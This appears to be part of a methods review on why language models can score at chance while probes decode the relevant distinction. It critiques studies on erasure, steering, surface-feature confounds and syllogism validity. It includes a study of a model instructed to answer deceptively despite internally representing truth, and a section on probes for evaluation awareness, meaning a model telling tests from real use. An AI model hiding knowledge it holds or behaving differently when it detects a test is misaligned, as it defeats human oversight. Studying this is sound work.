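The problem also appears in earlier layers. In six smaller models, changing the state along a learned direction moved the margin significantly further than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect. In one film review, replacing the whole state at a verb in layer 10 moved the margin by 9% of the difference between the two inputs' margins, while changing it along the learned direction moved the margin by 86%.

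Replacing the whole state could hide a real effect if two features in it cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz respond that the output receives only the net effect. That is a good reason not to credit the model with the larger number, but it is a weaker response when the aim is to explain a chance score, because the cancellation could be the explanation. Choosing pairs in which the second feature stays the same would test this.

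### What to measure when accuracy is already at chance

Erasure experiments usually test for a drop in accuracy, which can't happen if accuracy is already at chance. Erasing v from model B makes every margin 0.5, so the model answers YES to everything. Half of its answers change, but as many become right as become wrong, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Model A's accuracy also stays at 50%.

Changes in the margin are more sensitive. The change for each pair is the margin after the edit minus the margin before it. The average change shows whether the edit consistently pushes answers towards the donor's class. The average absolute change also detects effects whose direction varies between pairs. Transferring v from valid donors to invalid receivers changes B's margin by +2 for animals and −2 for plants, so the average change is 0 but the average absolute change is 2. Random edits also produce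 an average absolute change above zero, so the result needs to be compared with theirs.

Many studies divide the change by the difference between the donor's and receiver's original margins. In a model at chance, that difference averages close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept only tasks where the difference was reliably positive. For a model at chance, it is better to report the change itself, in logits.

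A second measure is how often answers follow the donor, but a poor choice of donors can make it useless. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) tested three vision-language models on yes/no questions about whether an object was in an image. The logit lens showed the correct answer in the middle layers for 68.5% to 91.0% of their errors. Zhang then replaced states in the wrong runs with states from correctly answered images whose correct answer was the same as the model's wrong answer, and counted how often the wrong answer became right. This happened in 0 of 50 cases in one model, 0 of 44 in another, and at most 1 of 50 at any layer and position in the third. Zhang concludes that the information in the middle layers doesn't cause the final answer.

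The design can't support that conclusion, because the answer would stay the same even if the replaced state completely determined it. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the donor is an image for which "no" is both the right answer and the model's answer, so the replacement would still produce "no". *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses a better donor, a corresponding input that the model answered correctly. If replacing the whole state with the one from this donor corrects the answer, researchers can then test smaller parts of the state.

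Amplification tests whether the model uses the distinction too weakly. One multiplies each item's own component along d by a factor k:

h_new = h + (k − 1)[d · (h − h_average)] d

Suppose this component contributes +0.1 to the margin for valid items and −0.1 for invalid ones, while everything else contributes random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then about 54%. Multiplying the component by 10 changes the contributions to ±1 and raises accuracy to about 84%, provided the edit changes nothing else. If the output doesn't depend on d, no value of k raises accuracy.

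Adding the same vector to every item is a different test. Near the output, it moves all the margins by roughly the same amount, which changes the cut-off but doesn't help the model distinguish valid items from invalid ones. This may partly explain why steering so often fails to correct errors. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) decoded whether code was correct from the hidden states of six diffusion models, which write text by gradually refining it, but steering gave no reliable gain. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same contrast for medical errors.

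In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a model had to report hazards, and probes had an AUC of 0.982. At standard strength, one steering method corrected 5 missed hazards and disrupted 5 correct reports. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 and disrupted 4, leaving 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Because these counts cover only cases with a real hazard, they don't show whether stronger steering made the model better at recognizing hazards or just more likely to report them.

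### Controls

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole state at the same layer and position | The answer may be unable to move there, or the subspace may have a larger effect than the model's own states produce |
| Edit many random subspaces of the same rank | Any edit of that rank might change the answer |
| Match the size of the edits | A larger disturbance might change more answers whatever its direction |
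| Repeat at several layers and positions | The model may use the information before or after the place tested |

One random subspace isn't enough for a comparison. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's states and found that as few as three could preserve the model's original accuracy or greatly reduce it, depending on which were drawn. Comparing against a single unlucky draw could make a relevant direction look irrelevant.

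Two edits of equal rank can change the hidden state by different amounts, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A control edit can match the original edit in the length of the change to the hidden state, or in its effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a random direction of equal length as a control when steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of the behavior under study from 0% to 86%, and erasing it cut the natural rate by more than half, while the random control changed nothing.

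The right layer to edit may differ from the layer where a probe performs best. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cites work on image models that count objects, in which information became decodable at one depth and affected the answer at another.

### A truth probe and the features behind it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer True or False deceptively and tested a probe on it. The model's answers were factually correct about 40% of the time, while the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

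They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen here from 16,384. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the margin was to each. The top 16 in the two rankings had two features in common. Each set in the table contains 16 features, and the "shared" set comes from longer versions of both lists.

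| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by alignment and how strongly they were active | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the margin was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Removing the shared features changed more answers than removing the aligned ones, even though it took away less of the state's length (5.7% compared with 13.9%), so edit size doesn't explain the difference. The model kept answering True or False throughout, so the edits hadn't broken its ability to reply.

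Despite the study's title, these results are evidence that the model uses the probe's direction, since removing it changed the most answers. The dissociation is between how closely individual features align with the probe and how much they influence the answers. Removing a closely aligned feature can do little because the feature is seldom active.

The results also don't show that the model uses the direction to tell true statements from false ones. The model originally answered True on 710 of 800 statements and False on the other 90. Removing the shared features changed 86 of the True answers (12%) and 4 of the False ones (4%). A shift of the cut-off towards False could produce this pattern. Setting a feature to zero removes its average contribution as well as its variation between statements, so it can move every margin the same way. To separate a shifted cut-off from a loss of discrimination,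 one could replace each feature with its average value and compare the margin's AUC before and after.

### Brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a task whose solution is known. They trained small two-layer models on sequences such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The models matched distant brackets with 98.2% to 100% accuracy, so erasing information from the hidden state could lower their accuracy, which it could not do for a model already at chance.

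Probes partly recovered how many brackets were open (correlation 0.67) and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure (0.35). The researchers then removed the subspace encoding this distance from the 64-dimensional states and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces.

| Dimensions removed | Loss from the distance subspace | Loss from random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
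| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket in the second layer lowered performance by 96.7 points on harder versions of the task, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend on this attention and not on the decodable depth and distance.

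One of their experiments complicates the second half of that conclusion. Each attention layer computes a query from the hidden state at the current position and compares it with keys computed from the hidden states at the positions it can attend to. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they accept that attention probably uses these directions.

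The timing of the edits may explain the apparent contradiction. The probes used states from the end of the last layer, and the erasure seems to have taken place there too. By then attention had already found the matching bracket, so erasing distance could only test whether the output head still depended on it. Their activation patching calls for similar caution. Patching before the second layer's attention restored none of the correct answers, which is the informative result. Patching after it restored all of them, but the researchers note that this was guaranteed because everything after that step depends only on the replaced state.

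### Why a small effect may not mean "unused"

Later layers can compensate for an edit. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers disabled some attention heads and later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. Models can also have more than one route to the answer. Sharma and colleagues trained four models on a grammar task. Blocking one attention connection in the second layer reduced three of them to chance, but the fourth failed only when they blocked the connection in both layers.

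Repeating the edit while holding later components at their values from the original run can show whether those components compensate for it. An effect that appears only when they are held fixed suggests that they normally counteract it. However, holding attention fixed also removes effects that depend on changes in attention. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's six smaller models, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the learned directions' excess over whole-state replacement.

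Correlated information causes the opposite error. If valid conclusions in a test are usually plausible too, erasing validity erases some information about plausibility, and a change in the answers may come from either. Erasing random subspaces doesn't control for this, because they have no special relation to plausibility. A better check is to give the edited model the correct validity labels, since its answers should recover only if the missing validity information caused the change. For a model at chance, one would look for recovery in the margins.

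An edit can also be too narrow. Suppose replacing the whole state moves the margin by 2 logits and replacing a four-dimensional subspace moves it by 0.1. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add, so about 1.9 comes from the rest of the state, which may contain the same distinction in other directions. Enlarging the subspace helps only to a limited extent, because removing most of the dimensions damages any model. It is more useful to fit a new probe to the part of the state that the edit did not change. If that probe still separates the classes, the edit was too narrow to show whether the answer depends on the distinction.

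## Separating the target distinction from surface features

A model's answer can depend on the target distinction and still be right only half the time, because it depends more on a surface feature. This is the fourth explanation, entanglement, but researchers use that word for three situations. The directions that encode the distinction and the surface feature may overlap in the hidden state, so that a change in one looks like a change in the other. Or the hidden state may encode them separately, while the output head gives the surface feature more weight. In the third situation, the problem is in the probe rather than the model, because only the probe has learned the surface feature.

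### Three models that score 50%

Suppose a model judges whether arguments are valid, and some of their conclusions are plausible while others are not. Let y be +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and let s be +1 for a plausible conclusion and −1 for an implausible one. All four combinations are equally common, so plausibility is no guide to validity. An item is congruent if plausibility points to the right answer (y = s) and incongruent if it points to the wrong one. The hidden state is h = (y, 3s), and the margin is the sum of its two numbers:

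m = y + 3s

| Argument | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 4 | Right |
| Valid, implausible | −2 | Wrong |
| Invalid, plausible | 2 | Wrong |
| Invalid, implausible | −4 | Right |

The model gets every congruent item right and every incongruent item wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its margins have an AUC of 0.75, because the valid argument has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairings. Among arguments with equally plausible conclusions, the AUC is 1.0, because the valid argument's margin is always 2 higher.

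Moving the cut-off to 3 or −3 raises accuracy to 75%, the most any single cut-off can achieve. A cut-off of 3 for plausible conclusions and −3 for implausible ones gives 100%. Subtracting a constant from every margin, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B, would therefore recover only half of the loss here.

Other margins give the same 50% for different reasons:

| Margin | Congruent items right | Incongruent items right | AUC overall | AUC at fixed s |
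|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + 3s | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 3s | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ys | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 if plausible, 0 if implausible |

A model with the margin 3s ignores validity, but it has the same accuracy on congruent and incongruent items as a model with the margin y + 3s, which uses validity. Comparing the margins for valid and invalid items at the same plausibility distinguishes the two models. A model with the margin ys judges validity correctly when the conclusion is plausible and backwards when it isn't. Splitting the items by congruence doesn't reveal this pattern, so it is safer to report results for all four combinations of validity and plausibility.

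### When the directions overlap

In the example above, validity and plausibility have perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that their directions are unit vectors a and b with cosine c between them, and that the state is ya + 3sb. A readout that points exactly along a gives the margin y + 3cs. If c is more than 1/3, the second term is larger in magnitude than the first, and the model again gets every incongruent item wrong.

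A readout perpendicular to b ignores plausibility. It keeps √(1 − c²) of the separation between valid and invalid arguments, which is 80% when the cosine c is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9. If the noise is equal in all directions and the separation along a corresponds to a d' of 2, removing plausibility lowers the best accuracy from 84% to 79% at a cosine of 0.6, and to 67% at 0.9. Even a large overlap therefore leaves a readout that beats chance, so overlap alone doesn't explain a chance score. There must also be a reason the model doesn't use that readout.

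A harder case is the state (s, ys), in which y is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe finds nothing, as with pitch and loudness in the example of angry voices. Fitting separate probes to the plausible and implausible items recovers y, because the second number is y in one group and −y in the other. The two probes therefore have opposite signs.

### When the probe learns the surface feature

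A probe can fail in the same way as a model. In the earlier example with state (y, 3s), suppose the probe is the difference between the class averages, fitted only on congruent items. The averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the probe scores each item by y + 9s. It classifies all new congruent items correctly, but only 50% of a balanced set. If the training set is balanced, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same kind of probe is 100% accurate.

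A slight imbalance is enough to cause this. If a share p of the training items is congruent, the probe's score is y + 9(2p − 1)s, and the second term is larger than the first once p exceeds 5/9 (about 56%). Logistic regression is more robust in this noiseless example, since it needs only a few incongruent items to recover y. With noisy states, it also gives weight to any surface feature that helps predict the training labels.

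### Scoring by congruence

The easiest test, which doesn't require hidden states, is to label every item by its surface feature and compare accuracy, or preferably margins, across the four combinations of surface feature and target class.

Psychologists devised this comparison to test people. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The researchers gave similar arguments to language models and new human participants, and both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Both also leaned slightly towards "valid" on neutral arguments made of nonsense words, so part of the tendency to accept arguments did not come from belief.

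Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of content on accuracy in a much easier task, which was to complete comparisons such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". So a surface feature may explain a chance score on a hard version of a task even if it doesn't lower accuracy on an easy version.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran the comparison on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three terms. They covered all 64 types of syllogism with ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and wrote plausible and implausible versions of each. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" validly imply that some dogs are cats. The researchers measured the content effect as

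CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

where A is accuracy on one of the four groups. This equals average accuracy on the two congruent groups minus average accuracy on the two incongruent ones. It is 1 in the toy model with the margin y + 3s, and 0 in a model that always answers "valid".

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B |
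|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% | 28.7% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% | 80.8% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% | 93.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.213 | 0.418 |

None of these models is at chance overall, but Qwen2.5-7B is well below chance on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. On a test made up mostly of such arguments, it would appear unable to judge validity. When plausibility is held fixed, though, all three models clearly distinguish valid from invalid arguments. Qwen2.5-32B accepts 60.9% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and only 2.0% of the invalid ones, so it represents validity and uses it.

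Scoring by congruence has three weaknesses. The content effect would be zero for the margin ys, because the two halves of the formula cancel. Small sets give wide intervals. With 24 congruent and 24 incongruent items, the difference in accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±28 points near chance. Congruent items may also be easier for some other reason, although using every syllogism type with both kinds of conclusion reduces that risk here.

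The biggest weakness of testing for surface features is that someone has to think of the feature first. One way to search for candidates is to fit a simple classifier that predicts the model's answers, rather than the true labels, from properties such as length, word counts and word order. A feature that predicts the answers well is worth testing.

### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

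Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the content effect to overlapping directions. They asked the models to judge whether the syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether conclusions presented alone were true. For each task, they computed the mean difference between the two classes at the last position before the answer.

They then tested each direction by adding or subtracting it to push the model away from its original answer. Steering power, the share of answers that flipped, was near zero in early layers and close to 1 in some late ones. In layers where it exceeded 0.75, the validity and plausibility directions had cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models according to one passage, and 0.48 to 0.64 according to another. Directions from two control tasks, judging harm and judging which of two terms is broader, had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

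At these cosines, a direction unaffected by plausibility would keep at least 77% of the separation, so the models could have done better. The measured overlap may also be too high, because the researchers grouped items by the model's own answers instead of the true labels. In the toy model with the state (y, 3s), the items that the model classifies as valid average (0, 3) and those it classifies as invalid average (0, −3). The measured "validity" direction would then be the plausibility direction, with a cosine of 1, even though validity and plausibility are perpendicular in the state.

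Qwen2.5-32B's answers create a milder version of this problem. If the four groups were equally large, 68% of the arguments it labeled valid would have plausible conclusions, versus 33% of those it labeled invalid. Its validity direction must therefore partly reflect plausibility.

Sorting items by the model's answer instead of the correct answer can't explain all of the overlap between the validity and truth directions. When the models reasoned step by step, nearly all their answers were correct, so the two ways of sorting were almost the same, but the cosines were about as high as before. The overlap may also arise because both directions partly encode an affirmative answer, since "valid" and "true" are the positive options and the vectors come from just before the answer in late layers. The control tasks also have two options each, but these are not as clearly yes-like and no-like. Using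 arbitrary answer symbols, with their meanings swapped on half of the items, would test this explanation.

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the overlap, measured by cosine, went with an increase of 0.056 in the content effect (95% interval 0.010 to 0.101). Part of this relationship may follow from the method, because a model whose answers follow plausibility more closely will have a validity direction that contains more plausibility information. Step-by-step reasoning cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.096 with little change in the overlap, so the overlap doesn't determine how biased the answers are.

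Cross-steering provides causal evidence that the two tasks share something that can change the answer. In nine of the ten models, adding the plausibility direction during the validity task flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half. Adding the validity direction had a similar effect on plausibility judgements. These results are consistent with the model confusing validity with plausibility, but also with the two tasks sharing a direction for affirmative answers.

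Finally, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average state in the plausibility task from the average state in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to every state at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but average accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The edit mostly shifted errors from incongruent items to congruent ones. If the second average weights the four groups equally, as the first does, accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on incongruent items and fell from 99% to 86% on congruent items.

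For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a much larger gain in accuracy, from 86.5% to 96.7%, with the content effect falling to 0.043. The 96.7% may be an error, because the paper gives the same figure for step-by-step reasoning in that model. The researchers also chose the layer by its effect on accuracy and bias, which makes a good result more likely.

They conjecture that the models conflate the two properties because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so the training data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. If so, training on more such arguments should reduce the content effect.

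### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) examines a surface feature of word order. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the first object control and the second subject control. A model that picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. The test set has 48 items in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind.

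The largest gap was in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. When asked who would leave, its accuracy on the subject-control items was 0.250, while the best linear probe scored 0.903. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the right person but defaults to the nearest noun when it answers.

The first figure is 6 items out of 24, with a 95% Wilson interval from 12% to 45%, and it comes from the most extreme of many comparisons. The second is the best score from well over a hundred probes, covering all layers and five ways of combining token positions. The best of 100 independent probes with no information would average only about 76% on 24 items, so selection alone is unlikely to explain 0.903.

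A more serious problem is that the verb determines the answer. All eight German subject-control items use the verb for "promised", and four of the English ones use "promised". A probe could learn from its labels which verbs go with which answer, even if the model had never learned this. Lu and colleagues checked for this by testing each verb with a probe trained only on the other verbs.

| Model | Same verbs in training | Verb held out |
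|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.986 | 0.972 |

Only the 14-billion-parameter model passed the held-out test. For the smallest model, the headline gap compares its answers with a probe that had probably learned a list of verbs. But the test is strict. Leaving out the German verb removes every German subject-control item, so the probe has to generalize from other languages. It also leaves 24 object-control items and 16 subject-control items in training, which biases the probe towards the wrong answer. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a model than the 14-billion-parameter model's success is in its favor.

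The answers don't fit a simple preference for the nearest noun either. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B picked that noun on only 14 of 24 object-control items and 18 of 24 subject-control items. The base version showed the opposite pattern from the instruction-tuned model, with higher accuracy on subject control (0.708) than on object control (0.375). With a prompt that listed both nouns, the instruction-tuned model scored 50% on each kind of item, averaged over the two orders.

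Whether the study supports the third or the fourth explanation depends on the model. For Qwen3-0.6B, it establishes neither, because the probe doesn't show that the model learned the distinction. An untrained-network baseline might settle whether it did, but the study doesn't include one.

In Qwen3-14B, the distinction can be decoded across verbs, and the model uses it. When choosing between two paraphrases, the model picked the nearest noun on 23 of 24 object-control items and 10 of 24 subject-control items. These rates give a d' of about 1.9, with a bias towards the nearest noun. In the example prompt, that noun is also the second option, so position could explain the bias. In the separate two-noun prompt, accuracy averaged over both orders was 90% on object control and 94% on subject control, so the subject-control deficit disappeared.

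The design also limits what any result could show about entanglement. The object is the nearest noun in both kinds of sentence, so a preference for the nearest noun shifts all the margins in one direction, just as a misplaced cut-off does. Separating the preference from the cut-off requires sentences in which the nearest noun changes but the answer stays the same. In "Mary was told by John to leave", Mary is still the one who is to leave, but John is now the nearest noun.

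Lu and colleagues also changed the hidden states. Steering Qwen3-0.6B along the probe's direction corrected none of its 18 wrong answers on subject control, which would fit the third explanation if the probe had found the model's own representation. They also replaced states at layer 26, ten layers after the best overall probe, with states from other items. This corrected wrong answers 37 percentage points more often when the model had answered the donor item correctly than when it had answered it incorrectly. Something in those late states therefore affects the answer, but it might be the donor's choice of noun rather than information about the verb.

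### Balancing or reversing the cue

If accuracy differs between congruent and incongruent items, the next step is to test whether the probe also relies on the surface feature. One can balance the feature within each class, so that it no longer predicts the label, or reverse it, so that it always predicts the wrong label.

A reversed test set, in which the surface feature always points to the wrong answer, is more informative than a balanced one. On a balanced set, a probe that follows the surface feature and a probe that has learned nothing both score 50%. On a reversed set, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, while a probe that has learned the target distinction scores 100%. Balancing is more useful in the training set, where it prevents the surface feature from predicting the label.

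*Structured but Silent*, which probed models for what a request would require, includes a partial reversal. A language model wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, and another checked that the correct labels were still clear. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The request already contains the answer, although the report's title suggests a need for live data.

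| Property with the misleading cue | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Needs processing or calculation | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Changes something in the world | 97.3% | 79.5% |

On the ordinary test set, the probe scored at least 97% on each property. Misleading cues barely reduced its accuracy on changes in the world, but reduced it much more on the other two properties. Its accuracy was still above chance (50%), so the cue didn't override all the information in the probe. The word-count classifier fell below 50% on the second property, as expected if it was following the cue.

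These results don't show how much of the drop the cues caused, because the misleading requests may also have been harder or more unusual. Testing each request with only the cue removed would separate these effects. The study reports the models' own answers only for the ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether the same cues mislead the models.

Balancing each feature separately may not be enough. Suppose valid arguments are either long and plausible or short and implausible, while invalid ones are either long and implausible or short and plausible. Length and plausibility are each balanced, but any probe that can combine them can tell valid arguments from invalid ones using those two features alone.

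### Moving the probe to another form

A probe that has learned the target distinction should work on items written in a different form, such as questions instead of statements or prose instead of multiple choice. The test is to fit the probe on one form and apply it to another without refitting.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers build these probes by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary requests. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and put the same tasks into all 36 combinations. Probe directions computed from the same combination on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37.

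Changing the wording could also reverse the apparent effect of model size. Researchers in this field score a direction by how far its AUC is from 0.5 at the best layer, then test whether larger models score higher. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations of wordings and negative for 15. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given combination largely recurred when Noël split the test items in half.

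The test items in one class were synthetic multiple-choice questions and those in the other were real user requests, and a classifier that used only word counts separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993. Noël then built meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two prompts within each training pair. For the four models with published scores, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published value. Almost any direction can score well on such a set, because the classes differ in many ways and the score is the best across layers, regardless of sign.

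The models may still represent being tested. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, which could reflect a shared concept or a shared cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the same kind of probe by using the format of benchmark prompts in other contexts, and reports that the probes mostly followed the format and failed to generalize once it changed.

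A probe can fail to transfer even when the model encodes the distinction in both forms. The new form may shift all the scores, which lowers accuracy but leaves the AUC high. The model may also encode the distinction in a different direction in each form. This can be checked by fitting a new probe on balanced items within the second form. If the new probe succeeds, the model encodes the distinction there and the first probe was too specific. In the state (s, ys), a probe trained on plausible items has an AUC of 0 on implausible ones, which suggests that the direction is reversed rather than that the information is missing.

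Successful transfer can mislead as well, because both forms may share a surface cue. Transfer is more convincing if a probe trained on several forms also succeeds on a new one, especially if a classifier using only word counts fails the same test.

### Minimal pairs

The members of a minimal pair, such as a valid conclusion and its matched foil, have the same value of the surface feature, so comparing their margins distinguishes a model that uses the target distinction too weakly from one that doesn't use it. In the toy model with the margin y + 3s, the valid member of each pair always has the higher margin, even though half of the answers are wrong. With the margin 3s, the two members always tie.

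The two sentences in a minimal pair must differ in some word or phrase, and a probe can learn that wording instead of the target distinction. "Told" and "promised" make a good minimal pair for a person, but the study of control shows how a probe can pass by memorizing the verbs. The remedy is to use many different words for the same change and to test the probe on words absent from training.

Removing telltale words can leave other systematic differences between the classes. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes that detect malicious requests and found that their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the probes had relied on those words. But an AUC below 0.10 means that the probes ranked the requests almost perfectly in reverse, so the edited requests still differed systematically. One possible reason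 is that malicious requests lost more of their words, and the gaps became a new cue. *The Illusion of Intent* also describes a better comparison, in which harmless and malicious requests share vocabulary but differ in intent.

### Removing the surface feature

If the surface feature is easy to measure but hard to balance, one can try to remove it from the hidden states, usually by using regression to predict each number in the state from the feature, subtracting the prediction, and fitting the probe to what remains. In the balanced toy example, this turns (y, 3s) into (y, 0), and the probe scores 100%. The method works equally well when the directions overlap, because the regression removes the part that varies with s and leaves ya intact. Projecting out b instead would keep only √(1 − c²) of the separation.

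Subtracting what the surface feature s predicts about the label y also removes part of the target distinction when the two are correlated. If their correlation is r, the subtraction leaves y − rs, and the gap between the class averages shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size. When the feature matches the label on 90% of the items, r is 0.8 and only 36% of the gap remains. When it matches on all of them, no gap remains, even if the model represents the distinction.

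In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as examples of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed the effects of source benchmark, number of options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the original result came entirely from the format.

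The fall was guaranteed because each type of reasoning came from one benchmark. Removing the source also removes every average difference between the types, so a model with a perfect representation of deductive reasoning would have produced the same result. The experiment does show that the original 100% was uninformative, since a probe for the source would score the same. Separating reasoning type from source requires several types of reasoning within each benchmark, or several benchmarks for each type.

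Removal can also be incomplete. Subtracting a linear prediction doesn't remove a nonlinear trace of the feature, and a measure such as response length may capture only part of what the probe uses. One should check that new probes, including a nonlinear one, can no longer predict the surface feature on held-out items. Some surface features are part of the distinction itself, as loudness is part of anger in the speech recordings, so removing them also removes some of what the probe was meant to find.

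Erasing the surface feature while the model runs tests its effect on the model's answers rather than on a probe. In the toy model with margin y + 3s, erasing s leaves y, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. With margin 3s, erasing s leaves every margin at zero. A rise in accuracy on incongruent items, without an equal fall on congruent ones, is therefore good evidence that the model was using the distinction but giving it too little weight. If accuracy doesn't rise, the model may not be using the distinction, or it may have a second copy of the surface feature that the edit missed. Checking whether the answers still follow the surface feature separates these two cases.

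## Choosing an explanation from the combined results

Most single results fit several explanations. For example, a successful probe is compatible with a mis-set threshold, an unread distinction or an entangled one. Choosing between them requires comparing all the results with those expected under each explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Margin AUC | Input classifier | Probe against untrained network | Probe on new surface forms | Accuracy on congruent and incongruent items | Editing the probe's direction |
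|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-set threshold | Well above 0.5 | Succeeds | Better | Succeeds | Equal | Moves the margin |
| Absent (a) | Near 0.5 | Fails | No better | Fails | Equal or unequal | No direction to edit |
| Unlearned (a, b) | Near 0.5 | Succeeds | No better | No better than untrained | Equal or unequal | No learned direction to edit |
| Unread (b, c) | Near 0.5 | Succeeds | Better | Succeeds | Equal or unequal | No more effect than a random edit |
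| Entangled (c) | Up to about 0.75 | Succeeds | Better | Succeeds if fitted on balanced items | Usually unequal | Moves the margin |

Rows that share a letter form a pair that no single test in the table reliably separates.

A classifier trained on the inputs can sometimes separate absent from unlearned (a). If it succeeds at the task, the inputs contain the needed information, which rules out absent. If it fails, either explanation is still possible, because the classifier may be too weak to find information that is there.

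The comparison with an untrained network usually distinguishes unlearned from unread (b). It can't when the untrained network already scores near the ceiling, and in that case an edit with no effect would fit both explanations.

Unread and entangled (c) can be hard to tell apart, because the model's answers can follow the surface feature in both cases, and an edit can mislead if the probe's direction overlaps with the surface feature's. Combining two of the tests separates them. Among items with the same surface feature, the two classes have similar margins if the distinction is unread and different margins if it is entangled.

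### The order of the tests

The order below puts cheap tests first and leaves each test until one can interpret its result.

1. Measure accuracy within each class and the AUC of the margins. If the AUC is high, fit a threshold on separate items. If this restores most of the accuracy, the chance score needs no further explanation.
2. Split the answers and margins by class and surface feature. This needs no hidden states, although its meaning may depend on the later tests.
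3. Test whether the input still contains the distinction at the point where it reaches the model.
4. Fit probes at several layers and positions, and fit the same probes to the raw input and to an untrained network.
5. Test the probes on balanced items and new surface forms.
6. Edit the hidden states where the probes succeed, and compare the effect with random edits and with replacing the whole state.

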